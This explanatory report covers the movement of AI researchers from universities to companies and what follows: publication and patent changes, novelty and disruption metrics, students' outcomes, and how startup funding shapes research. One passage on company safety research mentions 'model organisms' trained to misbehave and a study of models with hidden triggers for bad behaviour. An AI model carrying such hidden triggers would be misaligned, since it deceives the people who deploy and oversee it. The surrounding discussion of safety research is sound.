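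Miserocchi and colleagues suggest that universities' efforts to hire more women may explain the academic half of this pattern. Women may also have had different preferences, or fewer offers from companies, and job histories cannot distinguish between these explanations. The Census figures point the same way, with women going from 16% to 29% of academic AI researchers over two decades, but only from 19% to 23% of those in industry.

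The six firms don't include OpenAI or Anthropic, so someone who joined OpenAI instead of Google would not be counted here as having moved to a large firm.

### Are young stars 100 times likelier to leave?

A much larger figure appears in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026), a comment published in *Nature* in February, which says that young, highly cited scholars were 100 times more likely to move to industry. The figure comes from *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025). Schneier reposted the comment on his blog in March as *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*.

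The figure compares researchers about five years into their careers whose work is among the most cited with researchers ten years into their careers whose work gets an average number of citations. A statistical model fitted to data from nearly seven million papers estimates that the first group is 100 times as likely as the second to move to industry in the following year.

The groups differ in both career stage and citations, so the factor of 100 doesn't apply to young researchers compared with older ones, or to stars compared with others of their own age. It is also a ratio, so the share of stars who leave depends on how often veterans leave. If the average ten-year veteran has a 0.02% chance of moving in a given year, the young star's chance is 2%. If the veteran's chance is 0.2%, the star's is 20%, and a department would lose most of its stars within a few years.

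The method may also exaggerate the gap. Databases of papers generally show a move only when someone publishes again under a company's name, and many people publish less once they leave. Highly cited researchers are more likely to keep publishing, so the databases are more likely to capture their moves. Payroll records do not have this problem, and they show people under 40 leaving at about six times the rate of their older colleagues. That comparison ignores citations, so it does not contradict the larger figure, but it is a better guide to how much age matters.

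It is harder to establish why young researchers leave. An earlier paper with the same lead author, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), also found that moves to industry tend to come early in a career. It offered two possible explanations. People who want a company job may arrange to leave soon after their PhD, or companies may prefer promising young researchers to established ones. The ICLR test supports the second explanation, since the decision on a paper changed where otherwise similar people went.

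### The departures of 2026

None of these datasets covers 2026, when reporters began counting departures by name. A similar exodus from universities took place in the 1980s, but the companies and the range of subjects are new. *The Atlantic* roughly counted more than 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. The count includes people who left in earlier years, so it cannot be compared with the Census study's yearly rates.

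In July the news site The Information reported that departures had sped up markedly. 张雅琦's summary of the report, *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, names several of those who left. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign both joined Meta that month, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California had joined Google DeepMind in March. Jelani Nelson, who headed computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, joined Anthropic in July, as 新智元 reported in *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026).

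The companies were also hiring outside computer science. Since May, Google and Anthropic had hired three prominent economics professors, from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia, according to a *Washington Post* article that Jewish World Review republished as *AI poaching* (2026). Two of them went to Anthropic: Chad Jones, who joined while on leave from Stanford to study AI and economic growth, and Anton Korinek of Virginia. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman went to OpenAI. Economists at these companies study how AI affects jobs and write for governments and businesses, so they are assessing the effects of their own employers' products.

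Computer scientists who move usually give computing power as the reason, and some need it for work that universities also care about. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who joined Google DeepMind, said she needed data, computing power and a budget to research the safety of the most advanced models. Money matters too. 新智元 reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned staff that more and more people were joining for the pay instead of the mission. Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, said she worried about losing professors to AI companies, and The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026) names the prospect of stock market listings as an attraction, along with data and computing power.

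Some people turn the offers down. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, published on the law and security site Lawfare, Frazier (2026) warns that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. A New York University academic told Fortune that they had received "many" offers from industry but put teaching first (*AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages*, 2025).

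The named moves of 2026 were to both kinds of firm in the Census study, since Google and Meta now qualify as incumbents and OpenAI and Anthropic do not. All four can offer a professor large amounts of computing power, which probably matters more to the people moving than the company's age. Smaller research-first startups have trouble keeping even their founders. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, lost four co-founders within a year, and one of them, Lilian Weng, reportedly joined OpenAI two days after announcing her departure.

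### Leaving, or taking leave

Several of the professors in these reports have not resigned. Jones and Andrew Hall, a colleague at Stanford's business school, are away for the year, and Jain went to Google DeepMind on sabbatical. Universities commonly let tenured professors take a year or two off without pay and come back to the same job.

A leave of absence at first suits the professor, the company and the university. The professor can try out the company without giving up a post that would be very hard to get back, and the company can hire people who would never resign from a university. The university saves a salary and may get the professor back. But it usually can't appoint a permanent successor while it holds the post open, and the professor's students may have to find another adviser.

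Before ChatGPT came out in 2022, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's research lab let established academics keep at least a part-time university post while working for them, Fortune reports. Yann LeCun went on teaching at New York University while he ran Meta's lab. In the Census study, 9.9% of AI researchers whose main job was at a university also had a job in industry between 2001 and 2016, and 11.5% did between 2017 and 2021. The true shares are higher, because the payroll records leave out consulting fees.

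How many people return to universities is uncertain. Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70% of those who left for industry were still there five years later, so at most three in ten had returned to a university. The figure includes new PhDs who had no post to return to, so professors on leave may well return more often. It also covers only people who left by 2021, before companies offered the largest pay packages.

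Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley, expects most of his colleagues on leave to stay in industry. He told The Information that once he had a company's resources, he would find it very hard to go back to working with students who have little equipment. Pay may also keep professors in industry, because companies often hand over shares gradually over about four years, and a professor who returns after two gives up roughly half of them. Some do return, including Fei-Fei Li, who took leave from Stanford to run AI at Google's cloud business and went back in 2018, after less than two years.

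## What changes in research after people move

AI researchers who leave universities for companies publish far fewer papers afterwards. This doesn't show whether their research has got worse, because companies don't publish much of what their researchers find. Academics who stay may also drift towards the topics that companies care about, and students may lose their teachers. Economists know a fair amount about the people who move, but much less about everyone else.

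### Fewer papers, more patents

To estimate what people who joined companies would have published at a university, two recent studies compare them with people who moved to university jobs. People who never change jobs are a poor comparison group, because any move takes up time, and people who look for a new job may differ from people who don't.

Akcigit and colleagues used their payroll records to compare researchers who left universities for industry between 2004 and 2018 with researchers of the same age and field who moved from one university to another. Relative to what the comparison group's record would predict, those who went to industry published about 25% fewer papers in the year of the move, 49% fewer a year later, 59% fewer after two years and 64% fewer after three. The drop probably starts small because papers begun at a university keep appearing for a while after the person leaves.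 The gap was still widening when the study's follow-up ended, so the eventual fall may be larger.

Patents rose by 530%, but from a very low base. Before moving, these researchers averaged about 0.06 patents a year, or one every 17 years, and the increase would bring that to about 0.38, or one every two and a half years. Over the same period their papers would fall from about 2.1 a year to 0.7, so a typical mover gives up roughly four papers for each extra patent. The patent estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a doubling to an eighteenfold rise.

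The full dataset covers 42,000 researchers, but the sample contains only about 1,900 moves across both groups, because Akcigit and colleagues kept people who had spent four years at universities before the move and, if they left, four years outside them afterwards. This excludes anyone who soon went back. The sample still includes people who took jobs with little research in them, since "industry" here means any employer outside higher education. For example, a professor who becomes a data scientist at a bank would stop publishing for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

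Miserocchi and colleagues compared a narrower group, people who joined one of six large technology firms, with people who entered tenure-track jobs. After five years, those at the firms were publishing 57% fewer papers overall, with 46% fewer in AI and 65% fewer in other areas of computer science.

| | Census study | Study of the six firms |
|---|---|---|
| Where the movers went | Any employer outside higher education | Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta or Microsoft |
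| Comparison group | People who changed universities | People who entered tenure-track jobs |
| Years followed after the move | Three | Five |
| Change in papers a year | −64% | −57% (AI −46%, other computer science −65%) |
| Change in patents a year | +530% | Not measured |

The two studies followed quite different people. Those who joined the six firms had been publishing more than those who became professors, especially in AI. In the Census data, people who left for industry had been publishing less than those who changed universities, at 2.1 papers a year against 3.4. Some of those who changed universities were probably established professors, who put their names on their students' papers. Both studies still found similar falls in publishing, so it is fairly safe to say that the average mover's public output drops by about half or more.

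### How many papers are missing?

Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that about 1,050 fewer AI papers and 1,978 fewer other computer science papers are published each year because researchers choose the big firms over academic jobs. They advise caution because the estimate depends on how the movers' output was changing just before they left.

The method compares each person's output with their output in the year before the move. Suppose someone usually publishes two papers a year, works hard to publish three in the hope of getting an offer, and then publishes one a year at the company. The method would show a loss of two papers a year when the real loss is one. But if the same person had been improving steadily and would have reached four papers a year at a university, the real loss is three. The people who later joined big firms had been increasing their output faster than those who became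 professors, which could reflect either a temporary push or steady improvement.

Luck may also exaggerate the fall. Acceptance at a top conference depends partly on which editor handles a paper, and an acceptance makes a job at a big firm more likely. Companies will therefore tend to hire people who have just had a good year, and an ordinary year usually follows. Universities also hire people after good years, so the comparison group removes some, but perhaps not all, of this effect.

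A burst of papers just before a move could make the later fall look larger, so Akcigit and colleagues left out the year before the move and measured from the year before that. They still found a fall of 64%, so such a burst probably can't explain most of the decline.

The figure of 1,050 missing papers is probably too high for a more basic reason. It assumes that everyone who joined a big firm could have had a tenure-track job instead, but universities have a limited number of those jobs. If Google had not hired a particular graduate, the graduate might have joined a smaller technology firm and published no more than at Google. When a strong candidate turns down a professorship, the university usually hires somebody else, who also writes papers, though perhaps less influential ones.

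Paper counts also miss research that companies don't publish. Miserocchi and colleagues suspect that most of the decline in AI papers comes from movers doing research that stays inside the company, and they cite the rise in patents as support. Patents are a poor record of this work, since companies can also keep a training method secret or put it into a product without patenting it.

Unpublished work can still move a field forward. In September 2024, OpenAI released a model that it had trained to reason at length before answering, but it did not publish the training method. Other researchers could see from the model's results that the approach worked, but they had to work out for themselves how to do it. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method for training such models. A count of papers would include DeepSeek's contribution but not OpenAI's.

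### How novelty and disruption scores work

Publishing fewer papers would matter less if the remaining ones were better. Researchers who study science usually judge quality by citations, novelty scores or disruption scores, which measure different things and often give conflicting results.

Most novelty scores rest on the idea that new work combines things people rarely combine. The older method looks at the journals in a paper's reference list. If a paper cites a journal of linguistics and a journal of fluid mechanics, the method checks how often other papers cite those two together. Pelletier and Wirtz (2022), in *Novelpy*, describe several versions and provide free software for computing them. (Wirtz also co-wrote *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*.) In one version, the commonness of a pair of journals, i and j, is:

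commonness = (N_ij × N) / (N_i × N_j)

N is the number of journal pairs in all reference lists that year, N_i and N_j are the numbers of pairs that include each journal, and N_ij is the number that include both. Suppose there are 1,000,000 pairs, of which 10,000 include the linguistics journal and 2,000 include the fluid mechanics journal. If people combined journals at random, about 20 pairs would include both. If only 5 do, the commonness is 5/20, or 0.25, and the pair is unusual. A paper scores as novel if its least common pairs have very low commonness.

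Disruption scores use the papers that come later. A disruptive paper is one that people cite without going back to the work it builds on. The usual formula sorts later papers into those that cite only the paper in question (A), those that cite both it and something in its reference list (B), and those that cite only its references (C):

disruption = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

The score runs from −1 to 1. If 30 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite it along with its references and 60 cite only the references, the score is (30 − 10) / 100 = 0.2.

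If a new paper's references include one that 100,000 later papers cite, C becomes very large and the score falls to about 0.0002, even though just as many papers cite the new paper without citing its references. A researcher who moves into a crowded AI topic such as language models will therefore tend to look less disruptive, whatever the quality of the work. If a database has no record of a paper's references, B and C are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it.

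Missing references are central to the dispute over whether science as a whole is becoming less disruptive. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 105 studies and found that the large majority report a decline, including some that don't use citation data. Three of these researchers also wrote the best-known paper reporting the decline, published in *Nature* in 2023, so they are not neutral. Holst and colleagues argued that papers without recorded references create the apparent decline. The *Nature* team replied that the decline remains in the critics' own data.

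AI may be an exception. Tang and colleagues found that AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, when researchers were leaving universities for companies at a rising rate, but Cao and Cai found that AI patents became less disruptive over the past two decades. These field-wide trends can't show how moving changes an individual's research.

### Are the remaining papers better?

*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* tracked 143,000 researchers between 2000 and 2021. Those who moved to industry tended to write less novel and less disruptive papers afterwards. Wu and colleagues summarise the study as finding that novelty, disruptiveness and citations all fell further the longer researchers stayed in industry. An earlier paper by the study's lead author, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, compared movers with similar researchers who stayed in universities and found that citations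 rose only temporarily after the move.

Researchers' work becomes less disruptive as they age, so a study of people who move needs to compare them with similar people who stayed. The Jerusalem Post describes a study of 12.5 million researchers, who were most likely to do disruptive work early in their careers. AI researchers mostly move while young, so many would have become less disruptive over the following years in any job.

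Miserocchi and colleagues' findings were more favourable to companies. People who joined the six big firms became about 10 percentage points less likely to publish anything that others cited within three years. But those whose work others did cite became more likely to have an AI paper in the top tenth by citations, and less likely to have a highly cited paper outside AI.

Companies may let researchers publish only their most impressive results, which would improve the average published paper even if the research is no better than before. A paper from Google may also attract citations because many other Google researchers cite it, a possibility Miserocchi and colleagues plan to check. Large amounts of computing power probably do improve some papers.

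Papers from universities and companies show a similar split. *The Complementary Contributions of Academia and Industry to AI Research* (Liang et al., 2024) compares papers by university, company and mixed teams. Company teams got more citations, had higher disruption scores and built more of the models that set records on standard tests. University teams' papers were more novel, meaning they combined references in more unusual ways. These differences remained after adjustment for subject and for the team's size, seniority and prestige. Academics got more citations when they worked with company researchers, but these collaborations didn't make company teams' papers more novel.

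Company teams were more disruptive in this study, while individuals became less disruptive after joining companies. Both can be true if companies hire people who were already more disruptive than the average academic. For example, if the people they hire score 0.10 before moving and 0.07 after, while the average academic scores 0.03, company papers would still score higher than university papers. The fall might come from working at a company or from companies hiring people at their peak, and it is hard to separate the two without moving people at random.

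Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia*, measured novelty without using reference lists. They used software to pick out the methods, tools, datasets and performance measures named in about 16,000 papers and 21,000 US patents on language processing from 2000 to 2022. A language model estimated how far apart in meaning each pair of terms was. They counted the most distant tenth of pairs as novel and scored each document by the share of its pairs that were novel.

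Universities produced more unusual work than companies, and the difference was clearest in patents. The patent comparison is lopsided, because universities alone held only 470 of the 25,305 patents in the original collection, while companies held 21,669. Universities may patent only their more unusual inventions, while large companies patent many small improvements to protect their products. University and company papers combined methods that were about equally far apart, but company papers combined datasets with other things in more unusual ways, probably because companies have more data.

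Distance between terms is also a crude guide to originality. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer and tested it on standard translation data with a standard measure of translation quality, so it might well get an ordinary score, while a careless paper that mentioned many unrelated tools would get a high one.

### Which topics people study

Companies have long worked on a smaller set of AI topics than universities. In *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2022), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos measured the variety of topics in AI papers and found that it had stopped growing by the end of the 2010s. Papers with company researchers were less varied than university papers. They concentrated on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and gave less attention to other AI methods, the social effects of AI and uses such as health care. Houssard cites this work as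 evidence that companies are drawing the whole field towards a limited number of tasks and methods.

These data stop before ChatGPT, and the paper is now mostly useful as history. It also can't show what the field lost by narrowing. Deep learning turned out to be extremely productive, so concentrating on it was not obviously a mistake, and nobody knows what the neglected methods would have produced. Part of the difference comes from hiring. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* found that people who worked on deep learning were much more likely to move to industry, so companies may have gathered people who already shared an interest without changing anyone's mind.

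Companies also pay for research at universities. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) used the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify their funders. Companies funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. These figures are lower bounds because they count only acknowledged funding. Miserocchi and colleagues counted employers instead, and found that more than 45% of AI conference papers had authors who worked at companies.

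Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of the company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Companies may simply fund researchers who would have done well anyway. The company-funded papers also cited newer work, and they were slightly more likely than other papers to cite company-funded research. The preference for newer work might suggest a short research horizon, but the mix of subjects may explain some of it, because language processing and computer vision accounted for 58% of the company-funded papers and language processing is known for citing recent work.

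Academics may follow companies' interests even when companies don't fund them. IIM Bangalore's *The field factor*, a summary of research on science in general, reports that where companies publish a lot, research may gather around their priorities and draw academics away from more distant subjects. The leading universities seemed better able to keep a balance. However, companies may also publish heavily in fields with exciting new results, which would attract academics anyway.

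Miserocchi and colleagues compared the fall in movers' publications across subjects. Within AI, the fall was largest in computer vision and general AI and smallest in language processing, where companies have a big advantage in data and computing power. Elsewhere in computer science, it was largest in databases, human-computer interaction, security and robotics. The researchers worry that fewer people outside the companies will check whether robots behave safely or whether AI systems protect personal data. Their figures cover only the movers, so they don't show whether other academics have taken up the work.

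They also suspect that companies will neglect subjects with distant or uncertain commercial value, such as the theory of why large models work. This suspicion resembles the argument for long-horizon work in universities, but they have not yet tested it.

### Safety questions that companies leave alone

Safety research is a useful case because companies do a lot of it themselves. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams read the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted 80 papers by approach. To account for research that companies keep private, they also asked whether companies had a commercial reason to pursue each approach.

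They found few or no papers on multi-agent safety, safety by design, and "model organisms", three areas where they also expected companies' interest to stay low. Multi-agent safety concerns what happens when many AI systems interact. Safety by design means building systems with some guarantee of safe behaviour. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour.

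The forecast about model organisms has not held up well. Anthropic had already published one such study in January 2024, on models with hidden triggers for bad behaviour, and has published several more since. The gap in multi-agent safety is easier to explain by appropriability. If the problems come from different companies' systems interacting, a company that solves them will share the benefit with all its competitors.

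*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities, using 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. Over time, the companies focused more on work done before a model's release, such as testing it and training it to behave as intended, and less on problems that appear once people are using it, such as bias. The researchers found large gaps in work on medical and financial uses, misinformation, addictive features and copyright.

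A company has a reason not to publish on some of these subjects, since a paper showing that its product is addictive would help anyone suing it. It may still study them privately, but outsiders can then neither check the findings nor build on them.

### Students left behind

A professor who leaves also stops teaching, or teaches less. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), Gofman and Jin counted 211 AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, 149 for jobs in industry and 62 for startups. This average of about 14 a year is far lower than the number of departures in the Census data, which include many students and junior researchers.

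Gofman and Jin then found that after professors left, graduates of their universities founded fewer AI startups and raised less money for them. The effect was clear when the departing professors had tenure, came from top universities or worked on deep learning. They think the best explanation is that students learned less about AI, and they found that founders' knowledge of AI mattered for starting a company and raising money.

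A university that loses professors may be declining for other reasons that would also reduce the number of startups. Gofman and Jin tested for problems affecting a whole university or city and concluded that these were unlikely to explain the results. Some students may also follow their professors into companies, as Hinton's two students did when he joined Google. These students would start fewer companies, at least at first, even if they had learned just as much. Because the study measures startups, it can't show whether the remaining students wrote worse theses or chose different research problems.

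Evidence from 1930s Germany suggests that PhD students depend on senior professors more than other professors do. In 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome professors from German universities, so their departures had nothing to do with job offers or with how promising a field looked. The economist Fabian Waldinger found in *Quality Matters* (2010) that mathematics PhD students had less successful careers if their departments lost strong professors. In a later study of physicists, chemists and mathematicians, he found no such harm to the professors who stayed. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a professor who joins a company usually has time to make arrangements and can keep advising students from there.

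## How startup funding and product races change a research agenda

A professor who founds a company needs something to show before the investors' money runs out, which can shorten a research plan even if nobody orders a change. Founders still choose the problem themselves, so they seem to give up less freedom than professors who join Google.

### How a funding round sets a deadline

Suppose a startup raises $20 million and spends $1 million a month on salaries, computing power and rent. The money lasts 20 months. Finding new investors usually takes several months, and founders who wait until they are nearly broke have to accept whatever terms they can get. The startup's founders will probably want to start looking about eight months before the money runs out, which leaves 12 months. If hiring and setting up computers takes three months, the team has about nine months to get a result that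 will persuade the next investors.

A five-year project fits this schedule only if the founders can divide it into parts that each look like progress to an outsider. This is fairly easy when a model improves steadily on a standard test. It is much harder when a new kind of model may do worse than existing ones for years before it does better, so founders may put off that kind of project even if they believe in it.

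Founders could raise five years of funding at the start, but they would give up a large part of the company. Suppose investors value the startup at $80 million before investing. If they put in $60 million, they own 60/140 of it, or 43%. If the founders instead raise $20 million, make good progress, and then raise the other $40 million at a value of $240 million before the new investment, the investors from both rounds own about 31% between them. Founders who expect quick progress therefore have a good reason to raise money in instalments.

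Investors also like to pay in instalments, because they can stop if the work goes badly. Paul Gompers, an economist at Harvard, studied 794 venture-backed firms in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (1995). Investors checked on firms more often in industries that spent heavily on research and owned few physical assets. When research fails, investors have very little to sell to recover their money. The sample is much older than today's AI companies, some of which raise a billion dollars at once, but the reasoning still applies to most startups. Venture funds also typically have to repay their own backers after about ten years, which limits how long they can wait for results.

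Competition also sets deadlines for research. Suppose two companies sell similar models, and ordinary engineering halves the cost of running them every year. A two-year project on a new design has to cut the cost by more than three-quarters to be ahead when it finishes, unless the company can combine the new design with the ordinary improvements. A three-month project only has to beat what competitors will have in three months. Companies in a close race therefore tend to favour small, quick improvements, even when they have plenty of cash.

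### World Labs, from first money to sale

World Labs is a useful example because professors founded it and the main dates are public. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who created the ImageNet collection of labelled photos, started it in 2024 with three other computer vision researchers. One of them, Justin Johnson, had taught at the University of Michigan. They wanted to give computers "spatial intelligence", the ability to reason about the three-dimensional world. Li told Reuters, in *'AI godmother' Fei-Fei Li raises $230 million to launch AI startup* (2024), that the technology might eventually help with robotics and virtual reality.

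World Labs announced its first $230 million in September 2024, raised in two rounds that reportedly valued it at more than $1 billion, according to Silicon UK's *Pioneering Researcher Raises $230m For ‘Spatial’ AI Start-Up*. The founders already planned to have their first product ready by 2025, starting with virtual 3D spaces that users could control, according to Maginative's *World Labs Emerges from Stealth with $230 Million*.

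World Labs kept to its plan. It showed its first generated 3D scenes on December 2, 2024, and released a research preview of a faster model in October 2025. On November 12, 2025, 14 months after the funding announcement, it opened Marble, which generates 3D worlds, to everyone, according to World Labs' *Research & Insights*. Fourteen weeks later, the company raised another $1 billion. Autodesk, which makes design software, invested $200 million and became an adviser, according to Reuters' *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises $1 billion in funding* (2026).

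The chipmaker AMD invested in both periods. Its post *Investing in World Labs*, which explains the later investment, says the startup's roadmap was "already visible in the products and interfaces they ship". Investors don't always say so plainly that released products helped persuade them, but a post announcing an investment is also advertising.

On September 28, 2026, World Labs (2026) announced that it had agreed to join AMD. Li will become AMD's chief scientist, and the companies expect to complete the deal by the end of the year if regulators approve. The founders had raised $1 billion only seven months earlier, so they were probably not short of money. If World Labs had spent its entire first $230 million in the 17 months between its two funding announcements, or about $13.5 million a month, the new billion would have lasted about six years at the same rate. Its costs may have risen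 sharply, however, since larger models need more computing power. The company said it needed to scale up and get closer to the hardware.

The dates fit the funding mechanism well, but they don't show that investors changed what Li and her colleagues studied. The founders set out to build models of the 3D world and were still doing so when they agreed to sell. The schedule more plausibly affected the order of the work, with scenes that people can look at coming first and a larger robotics effort later. World Labs did not buy SceniX, a robotics simulation startup co-founded by Columbia assistant professor Yunzhu Li, until July 2026 (Li, Li and Casado, 2026, *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics*).

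### Does founding a company change a professor's topics?

Most research on professors who start companies measures how many papers they publish, not what the papers are about. In *Commercializing Science* (2010), Toole and Czarnitzki studied biomedical scientists in a US programme that funds research at small firms. The scientists' academic output fell after they started or joined a company. In *Faculty Entrepreneurs and Research Productivity* (2007), Lowe and Gonzalez-Brambila followed 150 founders from 15 institutions and found no such decline. The founders had been more productive than their peers before starting a company and remained so. The type of company may explain some of the difference, because a scientist with a federal grant to develop a particular product has probably committed a lot of time to it.

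Two studies looked at research topics. In one, *Attention to Exploration* (2021), Fini, Perkmann and Ross tracked every scientist at one large research university. Those who founded companies later worked more on topics that were new to them, and their papers had more influence. Fini and colleagues argue that developing a product forces scientists to learn about subjects outside their specialty. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect if starting a company narrowed a professor's interests.

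The other study, by Azoulay, Ding and Stuart (2009), followed 3,862 academic life scientists and found that those who patented went on to publish more papers, of about the same quality. Their papers also showed some signs of shifting towards questions of commercial interest. The two results are compatible, since a topic can be both new to a scientist and closer to a product.

There is fair evidence that commercial work changes professors' research topics, but little that it shortens their research horizons, because neither study measured how long the scientists expected to wait for a payoff. Most of the scientists also kept their university jobs, and many university startups never raise venture capital. Their position was very different from that of a computer scientist who takes leave to run a company with a billion dollars from investors.

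The timing of a professor's startup also matters, because investors' deadlines influence research much more when the professor starts the company first and does the research inside it. The Berkeley computing labs behind the data tools Spark and Ray worked to five-year horizons, as Ruff (2026) notes in *From Campus to Community Part Two*. Researchers from those labs founded companies after much of the research was done, so investors' deadlines could not have influenced that earlier work.

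### Startups that promise to wait

A startup can avoid the deadline by raising a very large first round. Several well-known researchers have raised a billion dollars or more before having anything to sell, and some have told investors to expect a long wait.

| Company | Money raised | What it says it will work on | What it has released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (founded 2024) | About $8 billion | A safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people | Nothing |
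| Thinking Machines Lab (2025) | $2 billion in 2025, then an undisclosed sum from Nvidia | AI that customers can adapt to their own needs | A service for adapting models in 2025, and its own first model in July 2026 |
| AMI Labs (2025) | $1.03 billion | World models, which predict what will happen in a physical setting | No product by September 2026 |
| Ineffable Intelligence (2026) | About $1.1 billion | AI that learns from its own trial and error | No product when it raised the money |
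| Discovery Loop (2026) | $1.2 billion | AI that runs experiments and learns from them | Tools for its own staff |

FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) gives the total for Safe Superintelligence, and Stanciuc's *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (2026) gives the sums for AMI Labs and Discovery Loop.

**Safe Superintelligence (SSI)** has gone furthest in refusing to release anything. Former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" (Fortune, 2024). SSI raised $1 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in April 2025, when investors valued it at $32 billion. It has about 50 staff, and $3 billion would pay each of them $2 million a year for 30 years. The cost of computing power, not salaries, therefore limits how long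 SSI can go without releasing a product.

In July 2026 Nvidia made an investment in SSI that the companies called substantial and FutureSearch estimates at $5 billion. SSI said the deal would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Nvidia invested only after its people had seen SSI's private research, according to the announcement (NVIDIA, 2026). So a startup can satisfy investors without releasing anything to the public if it shows them its work and the founder's reputation persuades them to look.

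SSI has still come under some pressure. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that some investors were thought to be pushing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. One investor, Gavin Baker, predicted a launch within days, but SSI had released no model, product or paper as of November 14, according to a FutureSearch forecast. Sutskever has softened the original plan a little, saying in an interview that even a company heading straight for superintelligence would release it gradually. Gross left for Meta in June 2025, after Meta had reportedly tried to buy SSI.

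Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025, thinks large language models are a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). His company, **AMI Labs**, trains models to predict a simplified description of what comes next instead of every pixel or word. In May 2026, researchers close to LeCun posted papers that supported the theory behind this method but found current versions brittle (Tech Times, *Yann LeCun World Models Bet*, 2026). A company under pressure to impress customers might not have published the second finding.

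In September, Michael Rabbat, a vice president at AMI Labs, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch article. The company has explored uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors, so it is still unclear who its customers will be.

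Ineffable Intelligence is the London company of David Silver, a professor at University College London who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind. Silver wants to build systems that learn from their own experience instead of from text people have written. AlphaGo's successor learned Go this way, by playing against itself, but Go has clear rules and a winner. Nobody knows how well the method will work where success is harder to define, so the project is a good example of slow, uncertain research.

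**Thinking Machines Lab**, which former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded in 2025, raised as much money as the others but released products much sooner. It launched Tinker, a service for adapting existing models, in October 2025, and released its own first model in July 2026, according to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026). NVIDIA announced in March that the company had agreed to use at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's computers, which is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A company that pays for so much computing will probably need customers soon. Four of its co-founders have left.

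**Discovery Loop** has the longest list of distant goals, including better medicines and cheaper solar energy, but it will start by working on its own machine learning. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded the company in August 2026 with three Google colleagues, and it now has 43 staff. Its AI agents will propose experiments, run them, study the results and try again. In the launch statement published by the investor Radical Ventures, Jacobs and Dean say the company will be its own first customer because this gives rapid feedback.

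A machine learning experiment can finish in hours, while a drug trial takes years, so starting with machine learning makes sense scientifically as well as financially. Finding good ideas to test is harder. Quoc Le, one of the founders, has said that current models are not very good at proposing original ideas, so people and AI will do that together at first (刘, 2026, *“只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业*).

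At a Stanford event the day after leaving Google, Jeff Dean said that a small team can concentrate on one goal and rent the computing power it needs, while large technology companies are better suited to building infrastructure and funding long-term research year after year (虎嗅网, *Jeff Dean离开Google后首亮相*, 2026). Google invested in Discovery Loop and will supply it with computing power, so the startup still depends partly on the company its founders left.

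These companies show that investors will sometimes fund alternatives to the dominant method. The Associated Press reported in *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026) that founders have attracted money by turning from chatbots to world models. But several companies are now making the same bet, and nearly all of these founders were famous before they raised any money. A professor with an equally good idea but no such reputation would probably get an ordinary funding round with an ordinary deadline. None of the five companies is even three years old, so it is too early to tell whether their investors will wait five years.

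### Hiring the staff without buying the company

Large firms can take over a startup's research team while leaving the company in place. The large firm offers jobs to the founders and the staff it wants, and pays the startup for a licence to its technology, usually a non-exclusive one. The startup uses much of that payment to buy out or repay its investors, then continues with the remaining staff, often under a new chief executive.

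Taking a non-exclusive licence to a startup's technology and hiring its staff is usually much faster than buying the company. In the United States, companies have to notify the government before large purchases of shares or assets and then wait while officials review them. Licensing and hiring deals often fall outside that rule. The large firm also avoids taking on the startup's debts and lawsuits. By contrast, AMD is buying World Labs outright and has to wait for regulators.

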